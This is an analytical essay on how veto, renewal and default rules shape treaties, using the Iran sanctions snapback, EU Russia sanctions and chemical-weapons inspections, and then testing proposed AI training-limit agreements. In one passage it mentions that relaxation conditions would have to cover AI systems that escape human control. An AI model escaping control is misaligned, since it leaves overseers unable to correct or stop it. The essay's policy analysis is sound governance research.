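Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the first resolution, while Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. South Korea had submitted the text as the Council's president because the procedure required a vote. Russia and China proposed the second resolution, which would have delayed the sanctions until 18 April 2026. The Council rejected it, as Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025) also reports. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

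Neither resolution came close to the nine votes it needed, so no Western government had to use a veto. The design still determined the outcome, because Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions even if the nine governments that voted against continued relief had supplied the nine votes needed to adopt them.

Russia told the Council that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for snapback, and called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the United States, whose withdrawal in 2018 had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it expected. That complaint has some merit, because Iran began exceeding the deal's limits only after the Americans left. But as the British representative pointed out, Resolution 2231 required only that a party to the deal give notice. The drafters had removed the veto by letting one government's accusation start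 the process.

Russia and China have refused to recognise the result. In October 2025 they joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired on schedule. The restored sanctions forbid sales of most heavy weapons to Iran, and Russia and China are its most likely suppliers. The UN's sanctions committees also work by consensus, so the two governments can obstruct the officials and experts who would normally watch for violations. The EU and the United Kingdom, by contrast, quickly restored their own measures.

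### How the EU got round a recurring veto

For years, EU governments had to renew their sanctions on Russia every six months, and any of the 27 could block a renewal by voting against it. (An abstention does not block a decision, so the EU's version of unanimity is slightly looser than the strict one.)

In January 2025 Hungary threatened to let the EU's economic sanctions on Russia lapse. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, linked them to an unrelated dispute with Ukraine, which had stopped carrying Russian gas to central Europe. Hungary gave way in return for a non-binding statement on energy security (Liboreiro, 2025, *Hungary backs down from veto threat and allows renewal of EU sanctions*). In March it blocked renewal of separate sanctions on more than 2,400 people and organisations until less than 48 hours before they were due to expire. The other member states then took four people off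 the list, including three whose removal Hungary had requested (Liboreiro, 2025, *Hungary drops veto and agrees to prolong EU sanctions on Russian individuals*).

The concessions were small, which suggests that Hungary did not want to be blamed for a collapse. But a lapse of the economic sanctions would have released about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets. Even a small chance of that was alarming, especially once the EU began considering using the money to support a loan to Ukraine.

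On 12 December 2025 the EU put the assets under a second legal basis, Article 122 of one of its founding treaties, which covers economic emergencies and needs only a qualified majority. That normally means 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) forbids any transfer of the assets and has no expiry date. The measures are supposed to end when three conditions hold:

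- Russia has stopped its war.
- Russia has paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction to spare the EU economic harm.
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

The Commission must review the regulation every year, starting by the end of 2026. The freeze does not end automatically when the conditions for ending it are met. As Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU*, the Commission has to propose ending it and a qualified majority has to agree. Hungary could previously have released the money by voting no, but it would now need the support of the Commission and at least 14 other governments.

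Orbán called the move unlawful. Belgium, where most of the assets are held, voted for it but reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in stating that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the EU used an economic power for what is mainly a foreign policy measure. The objection is serious because the assets had already been under sanctions for nearly four years, and the main change was to the voting rule. The EU replies that returning the money to Russia would prolong the war and damage Europe's economy.

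Russia's central bank sued in the EU's General Court in February 2026, arguing among other things that the decision needed unanimity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU's Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026). If the court agreed, the freeze would probably depend on the ordinary sanctions again.

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia are less fragile than they were. After a change of government in Hungary, EU leaders agreed in June 2026 to renew them for a full year. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) reports that this was the first twelve-month renewal. The sanctions now run until 31 July 2027, according to the EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026).

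The sanctions on individuals caused more trouble. Machová's *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* (2026) reported that Slovakia opposed a 12-month renewal at the start of September. France then cited national security in demanding that the others remove the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov from the list. Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) connects the demand to a prisoner release with Azerbaijan. Luxembourg wanted the same for Mikhail Fridman, who was claiming $16 billion from it. Governments extended the sanctions by a week to keep talking.

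They settled hours before the new deadline on 22 September. They removed both men from the list and renewed the roughly 3,000 other listings for three years, according to The Express Tribune's *EU renews Russia sanctions* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Latvia, the last holdout, abstained. Its prime minister announced that France would start talks with Latvia about joining a French nuclear deterrence initiative, so Latvia may have received something in return for abstaining.

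Hungary's new government had therefore not solved the problem, because France and Luxembourg found the same veto useful. The deal did reduce the chances to use it, since governments now have one deadline by September 2029 instead of the six they would have had with six-monthly renewals.

The freeze on the Russian central bank's assets is still in place. But a default only preserves what already exists, and using the assets takes a new decision. In December 2025, the EU chose instead to back a €90 billion loan to Ukraine with its common budget. In November 2026, its ambassador in Kyiv said that adding the assets to talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*).

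### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the accused government has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. The test ban treaty, by contrast, allows an inspection only if its council votes for one.

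No member has requested a challenge inspection, although governments have accused Syria, Russia and others of violating the convention. The council vote can hardly explain this, because the inspection would go ahead if as few as 11 members abstained, stayed away or sided with the accuser.

The accuser faces other risks. It must say where inspectors should look and why, which could expose its intelligence sources. The accused can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, long enough to move a small stock of chemicals or clean a laboratory. It can also shield sensitive equipment from view. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will say they have cleared it and may demand an inspection of the accuser's sites in return.

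Governments have also had less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the United Kingdom invited inspectors to take samples on its own territory. In Syria, inspectors worked through fact-finding missions that needed the government's cooperation. The longer nobody uses the procedure, the more extreme a first request would look.

Governments were also wary of facing such inspections themselves. The United States proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" in 1984 but retreated after the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted the idea. Congress's 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow.

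The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though that effect would be hard to detect. Routine inspections have a much clearer record. Inspectors have carried out thousands of them and confirmed that members destroyed all their declared stockpiles, with the United States finishing last, in 2023. Routine inspections follow a schedule, so no member has to accuse another. Drafters who want members to use a default against vetoes should probably let the inspectorate start the process, or have it start on a fixed schedule.

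### When nobody can end a rule

Default renewal leaves a state free to withdraw. It forces the state to act openly, which makes withdrawal politically harder, but that did not stop North Korea. Default renewal also can't make governments enforce a measure, as the divided response to the Iran sanctions shows.

A more fundamental objection is that rules that are hard to end may outlive their purpose. The UN sanctions on Iraq are a severe case. The Council imposed them in August 1990 without an expiry date, so lifting them required another vote, which the United States or Britain could veto. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease them, and many aid workers blamed them for widespread hunger and disease. The Council made an exception that let Iraq sell oil to buy food, but it lifted the main sanctions only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

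Other governments learned from this. In 2000 and 2001, the Council put time limits of 12 to 18 months on new sanctions on Ethiopia and Eritrea, Sierra Leone's diamonds, and Liberia. France and Russia in particular did not want to let another permanent member continue sanctions indefinitely. Iran likewise accepted snapback in a resolution that would expire after ten years. States may therefore refuse a commitment they can't expect to end later, or insist on an expiry date.

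The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a default can also fix who belongs to a privileged group. It recognises as nuclear powers only the states that tested a weapon before 1967. Changing that would take an amendment, which any of the five recognised powers can veto. India objected from the beginning to dividing states this way and has never joined.

A rule can also stay in force but become too weak, as a fixed compute threshold would. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, after four years the threshold would permit a model that would originally have needed 64 times the permitted computation. Default renewal might make this worse, because it would remove the deadline that forced members to discuss a stricter threshold.

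### Letting a majority end it

Drafters have several choices between an agreement that one state can end and an agreement that only everyone together can end. For a body of ten members, the main ones are:

| Rule | How many states it takes to end the agreement |
|---|---|
| It lapses unless all renew it | 1 |
| It lapses unless a majority renews it | 5 |
| It continues unless a majority ends it | 6 |
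| It continues unless three-quarters end it | 8 |
| It continues unless all agree to end it | 10 |

Replacing unanimous renewal with majority renewal removes the single-state veto. Moving from there to majority termination, under which an agreement continues unless a majority votes to end it, changes the vote count by only one state. It could matter more in practice, because governments sometimes fail to decide anything, as when the WTO's e-commerce moratorium first lapsed. A majority termination rule would have kept the moratorium going.

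In 1995, Indonesia and ten other states proposed a similar rule, under which the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have renewed automatically every 25 years unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. The first decision would have been due in 2020, and the nuclear powers would have had to ask for support again. A vote then would also have put the treaty at risk during a pandemic and worsening relations between the great powers, though it is hard to imagine a majority voting to end it.

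Letting a majority end a limit has its own weakness where a few states matter much more than the rest. Governments with nothing at stake could end a limit that the indispensable states wanted to keep, or keep one that those states found intolerable, and they would then leave the agreement. Requiring separate majorities, as the Montreal Protocol does for tighter limits, would reduce that risk.

Scheduled reviews can keep rules up to date if the reviewers have some power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's reviews can fail without endangering the treaty, but they can't change its rules. The EU's annual review of the asset freeze is somewhat stronger, because the Commission can follow it with a proposal that governments decide by qualified majority. An AI agreement could give a review body similar power over technical rules, while making it much harder to end the agreement than to change those rules.

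Where governments insist on a fixed term, drafters can still avoid a sudden lapse. EU governments must agree unanimously on each long-term budget, but if they miss the deadline, the spending limits from the old budget's last year stay in force until they agree on a new one. A holdout therefore can't threaten to leave the EU without spending limits. However, a government that likes the old limits has little reason to hurry.

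## How would these rules work in the AI agreements now proposed?

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit AI training, with very different rules on decisions, duration and exit. No government has adopted any of them, so the best way to test the rules is to examine what each government could do under them.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed of these drafts. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An earlier version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same wording but a larger governing council. Finke proposes a temporary agreement and assumes that the NATO countries and China sign it.

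| | Scher and colleagues | The book's draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China | A council of 15 | All parties |
| Vote needed to change the training limit | Both | A majority, after 24 hours of seeking consensus | All parties, or a chosen subset |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months, and the leaver gives up its large chip clusters | The same | Four months |

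### What happens when the two governments disagree

Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold slightly below the compute developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that an Executive Council would govern by consensus. The council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. A technical body would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote, even on amendments.

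Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions", because both governments would have to agree to any relaxation. This is true of the numerical limit written in the text, but either government could also block decisions that keep the limit effective.

| Decision | What happens if one government refuses | Effect on the limit |
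|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | It stays where it is | Protects it |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run does not start | Protects it |
| Allow a new training technique in such runs | Developers may not use it | Protects it |
| Lower the limit | An emergency cut lapses after 30 days | Weakens it over time |
| Inspect a suspicious site at short notice | No inspection | Weakens it |
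| Appoint a new head of the technical body | The post is empty once the term ends | Weakens it |
| Declare that a member has cheated | No finding | Weakens it |

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspection rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it, but their rule would let either government stop an inspection, including one of its own sites. Inspectors would still monitor declared data centres continuously without a new vote, and both countries would use their intelligence agencies to look for undeclared ones. Short-notice inspections are meant for cases where those methods have found something suspicious, which is when the suspected government has most reason to block one.

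The technical body would be led by a Director-General, who would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Only the Director-General could make an emergency cut. A government that wanted to prevent such cuts could therefore block the appointment of a successor, as the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals tribunal. The council would also adopt the budget by consensus, so the same government could block funding.

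If a council member blocked a finding that it had cheated, the other could respond without the council's permission. Any party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The council would review the action afterwards, but the government that took it could block any criticism. Enforcement in the most serious disputes would therefore depend on what each government was willing to do to the other.

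### How a limit weakens when nobody changes it

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a developer needs 1/*g* as much computation as the year before for the same result. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower a limit *L* to *L*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. With threefold annual improvement, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴/27, or about 3.7 × 10²², after three years.

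If one government vetoed every reduction, the limit would still be 10²⁴ FLOP, but by then that would be enough to train a model as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. GPT-4 was the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI, and only about 30 had done so by 2025. A veto on tightening can therefore undo most of the limit's effect without any vote to relax it.

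Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which may be too low. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, a halving every 8.4 months, works out to about 2.7-fold a year. The error margins in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) imply a plausible range of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found improvements of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, though it calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by subjectively weighting different capability levels.

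Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubles about every 13 months when computation is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That amount is a millionth of the proposed limit, so the rate at the limit could be quite different.

| Improvement per year | What a 10²⁴ limit must fall to after three years | When it must reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 1.5 × 10²³ | After 7.2 years |
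| 2.7× | 5.1 × 10²² | After 4.7 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²² | After 4.2 years |
| 10× | 10²¹ | After 2 years |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | After 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 60× figure measures catching up, or how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of capability with less computation, partly by training on the output of stronger models. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version thought 60× was too high for this kind of progress but 3× was too low. Models trained before an agreement would still exist, so developers could keep learning from them. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats any figure from 3× to 60× as possible, and warns that limits on computation would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

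But a limit might itself slow the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped more as training runs grew, so developers who couldn't enlarge their runs might see smaller gains.

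### The research ban and the second veto

Scher and colleagues would combine the limit with a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. If the ban worked perfectly, the limit would never need to fall. If it cut annual improvement from 3× to 1.5×, the limit would have to fall only to about 3 × 10²³ after three years.

The ban is needed because lowering the chip limit would soon be impractical. The draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. With threefold annual improvement, that allowance would have to shrink to 0.6 of a chip after three years to give the same protection.

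The ban might be easier to enforce than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement might come from better data, and it would be hard to stop companies from collecting better data for permitted products. The two governments would also have to agree on any lasting extension of the ban to a new kind of research, so the veto could weaken the ban as it does the limit.

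The draft's rule for approving individual runs is a better safeguard. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in writing and at the site, before it began. If China vetoed a lower limit, the United States could still enforce one by refusing every run above 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in any member country, including China. China could do the same if the United States vetoed a lower limit.

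A veto on lowering the limit would therefore do much less damage than the first calculation suggests, until runs below 10²² FLOP became dangerous. Those runs need no approval, and 16 H100s could complete one in about a week. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for such runs to become dangerous if 10²⁴ was the right limit at the start. However, Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ for the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the equivalent limit in December 2026 would be about 2.3 × 10²³, so some of that time has already passed.

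Either government could also abuse this power, for instance by refusing all of its rival's runs until it won a trade dispute. The rival would probably do the same, and all training above 10²² FLOP would stop. That would be a fairly safe way for the agreement to break down, although companies that lost permitted projects would press their governments to leave. The book's draft has a weaker default, under which a developer could go ahead with a proposed run if the international agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days.

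Other proposals deal with the drift through frequent reviews. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposal in which governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and a paper that recommends revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. At threefold annual improvement, a limit would weaken by a factor of three between yearly reviews and by about 20% between two-monthly ones. The EU's AI Act leaves revising its threshold to an office of the European Commission. An international body could revise a threshold as quickly only if governments gave up their right to approve each change.

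### Who can end Finke's agreement

Because nobody has agreed when it would be safe to lift a limit, Finke proposes that the parties accept one for five years and set up an organisation to recommend conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. One possible condition is approval by a council of experts, and another is that paid testers fail to make a powerful model produce harmful output.

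After five years, the parties could accept the proposed conditions or extend the agreement for two years. If they did neither, it would end. NATO's 32 members and China make 33 governments, any one of which could end the agreement by refusing both options. If each had an independent 98% chance of agreeing to an extension, the chance that all 33 would agree would be about 51%. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties decide if agreement among all of them looks too unlikely.

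Under this design, a veto helps a cautious government much less than a reluctant one. Suppose the United States wanted to lift the limit and Germany thought the proposed conditions were too lax. Germany could reject them, but if the United States also refused an extension, there would be no limit, so Germany would probably accept the lax conditions. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, by contrast, a council member could keep the existing limit in place by rejecting a relaxation.

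The limit could also weaken a great deal before the first scheduled decision. Finke assumes a limit on computation but no ban on research. If efficiency tripled each year, an unchanged limit would permit the equivalent of 243 times as much computation after five years.

Finke rates fixed terms as poor at tracking whether the danger has passed, which Finke ranks as the most important quality. The five-year term is a stopgap while the parties look for better conditions, but its deadline would favour whichever government most wants the limit to end.

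The survey of past treaties in the appendix to Finke's paper has some mistakes. It gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months rather than three, and says the parties extended New START a month before it expired rather than two days, but neither mistake affects the proposal. More importantly, it says Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, when Japan did so less than 13 years after signing. This error makes the treaty look far more durable than it was, which weakens Finke's use of it to justify omitting a withdrawal clause in some cases.

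### If new evidence shows more danger

Suppose that in the second year, testers find that a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well within the limit, can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Director-General could lower the limit the same day. Thirty days later, both governments would have to approve the change. China might think the tests exaggerated the danger, or suspect the United States of trying to stop a Chinese developer that was catching up. If China refused, the limit would go back to 10²⁴. American inspectors could still refuse new runs of that size. But the model would still exist, and the draft controls the use of finished models much less than the training of new ones.

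The book's draft would handle this better. Its council has seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If they could not reach consensus within 24 hours, eight votes could keep the lower limit, even if both the United States and China objected. But eight votes could also raise the limit. If only ten members attended, the minimum for a valid meeting, six votes could do either.

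Finke's proposal has no procedure for lowering the limit. The parties could negotiate an amendment, but under the usual rules of treaty law it would bind only those that accepted it. The national institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' proposal could pause work on the dangerous model without changing any threshold. How quickly they acted would depend on how many had to agree and whether the developer's government would enforce the pause.

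### If one government changes its mind

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a new American president who thought the limit was a mistake could not raise it without China's agreement. The United States could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes further than any they could readily find in past withdrawal clauses.

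The clause is meant to stop countries from leaving in order to race to build more powerful AI. It might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. A great power leaving for that reason would be unlikely to give up the chips it needed. It would also have little reason to give notice, because it would lose its chips and still face Protective Actions after it left. It could instead stay in the agreement and block inspections, budgets and appointments.

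Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures they left out of the draft. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or countries could keep their most important chips in a third country, which could seize them. With these measures, even a great power would lose a lot by leaving. But each government would have to trust its rival not to shut down computers that its own hospitals and businesses might depend on.

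Leaving Finke's agreement would be much easier. The new president could cite extraordinary events, give four months' notice and keep the chips, or wait until the agreement came up for renewal in year five. Any five-year period includes a US presidential election, so the president who signed the agreement might well have left office by then.

The book's draft has almost the same exit clause as Scher and colleagues' draft. A new government would probably be more tempted to leave under the book's draft, because it could be outvoted on the limit and would have no veto.

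### If an outsider starts to catch up

Finke chose the four-month notice period by considering a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day of building would be free of the limit at about the time the outsider was ready to train.

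If intelligence agencies noticed the outsider's building work two months late, the outsider would have a two-month head start. Better algorithms would also let it use a smaller data centre, which it might build faster. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shrink.

A more serious problem is that one country outside the agreement could end the limit for everybody. If the United States left to stay ahead of that country, China would have a strong reason to leave too. The two leading developers would then be racing again because of a country that might still have been well behind them.

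Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach. Members would stay bound by the limit and pressure the outsider by withholding chips and imposing sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres. No council member could veto this, because each party could act alone. The threat would probably be credible against a small country, but much less so against Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons. An attack on either could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

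The council could instead offer the outsider a seat. Both governments would have to agree, and the new member would then have its own veto, which it could use to protect the project that earned it the seat.

### Would Washington or Beijing accept being outvoted?

Scher and colleagues say that giving the two governments control reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". They are probably right about what the two governments would accept. Both governments accepted binding votes under the Montreal Protocol, but neither expected its limits on chemicals to affect the balance of power. On security questions, they have usually kept a veto or a way to refuse, as with the American law on chemical weapons inspections.

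Weighted voting would not solve the problem if the weights reflected computing power. With about 75% of it, on Epoch AI's rough figures, the United States could decide everything alone under a simple majority. China, with about 15%, would have a veto only if decisions needed more than 85% of the votes. Both countries would then have one, as they do in Scher and colleagues' draft. Governments could also gain votes by buying more chips, which the agreement is meant to discourage.

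Drafters could instead let the limit fall when one of the two governments and most other members agreed, so that neither government could block a reduction alone. But the United States would see this as a rule that lets China and its friends restrict American companies, and China would see the same danger from the United States and its friends.

Neither government would have to lose a vote if the reductions were automatic. The limit could fall to a third of its previous level each year unless both agreed to stop the cut:

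| Year | Limit in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² |

Each government would accept the whole schedule when it signed. After that, a government that wanted the cuts to continue could veto any attempt to stop them. The right rate is hard to choose, however. If efficiency improved by 1.9 times a year, the limit would be four times stricter than necessary after three years. If it improved tenfold a year, the limit would be 37 times too loose over the same period. The two governments could agree to correct the schedule, but one of them might prefer the incorrect limit and veto the change.

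They could also reverse the default for emergency cuts, so that a cut by the Director-General stayed in force unless both governments cancelled it. This would remove the 30-day problem, but it would also let one official, backed by one government, hold the limit down against the other's wishes for as long as the agreement lasted. Governments might accept that if the agreement capped the size of each cut. Otherwise they would have even more reason to fight over who became Director-General.

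Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement without any other country's consent, and their inspectors could refuse to allow larger training runs in London or Bangalore. This would leave every other country in a weaker position than a government that sometimes loses a vote. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to have enough influence to persuade nearly every other country to join. But India has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years over a less unequal arrangement, and the countries that make essential chips and equipment could demand council seats in return for joining. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each got a seat, five governments instead of two could block a reduction in the training limit.
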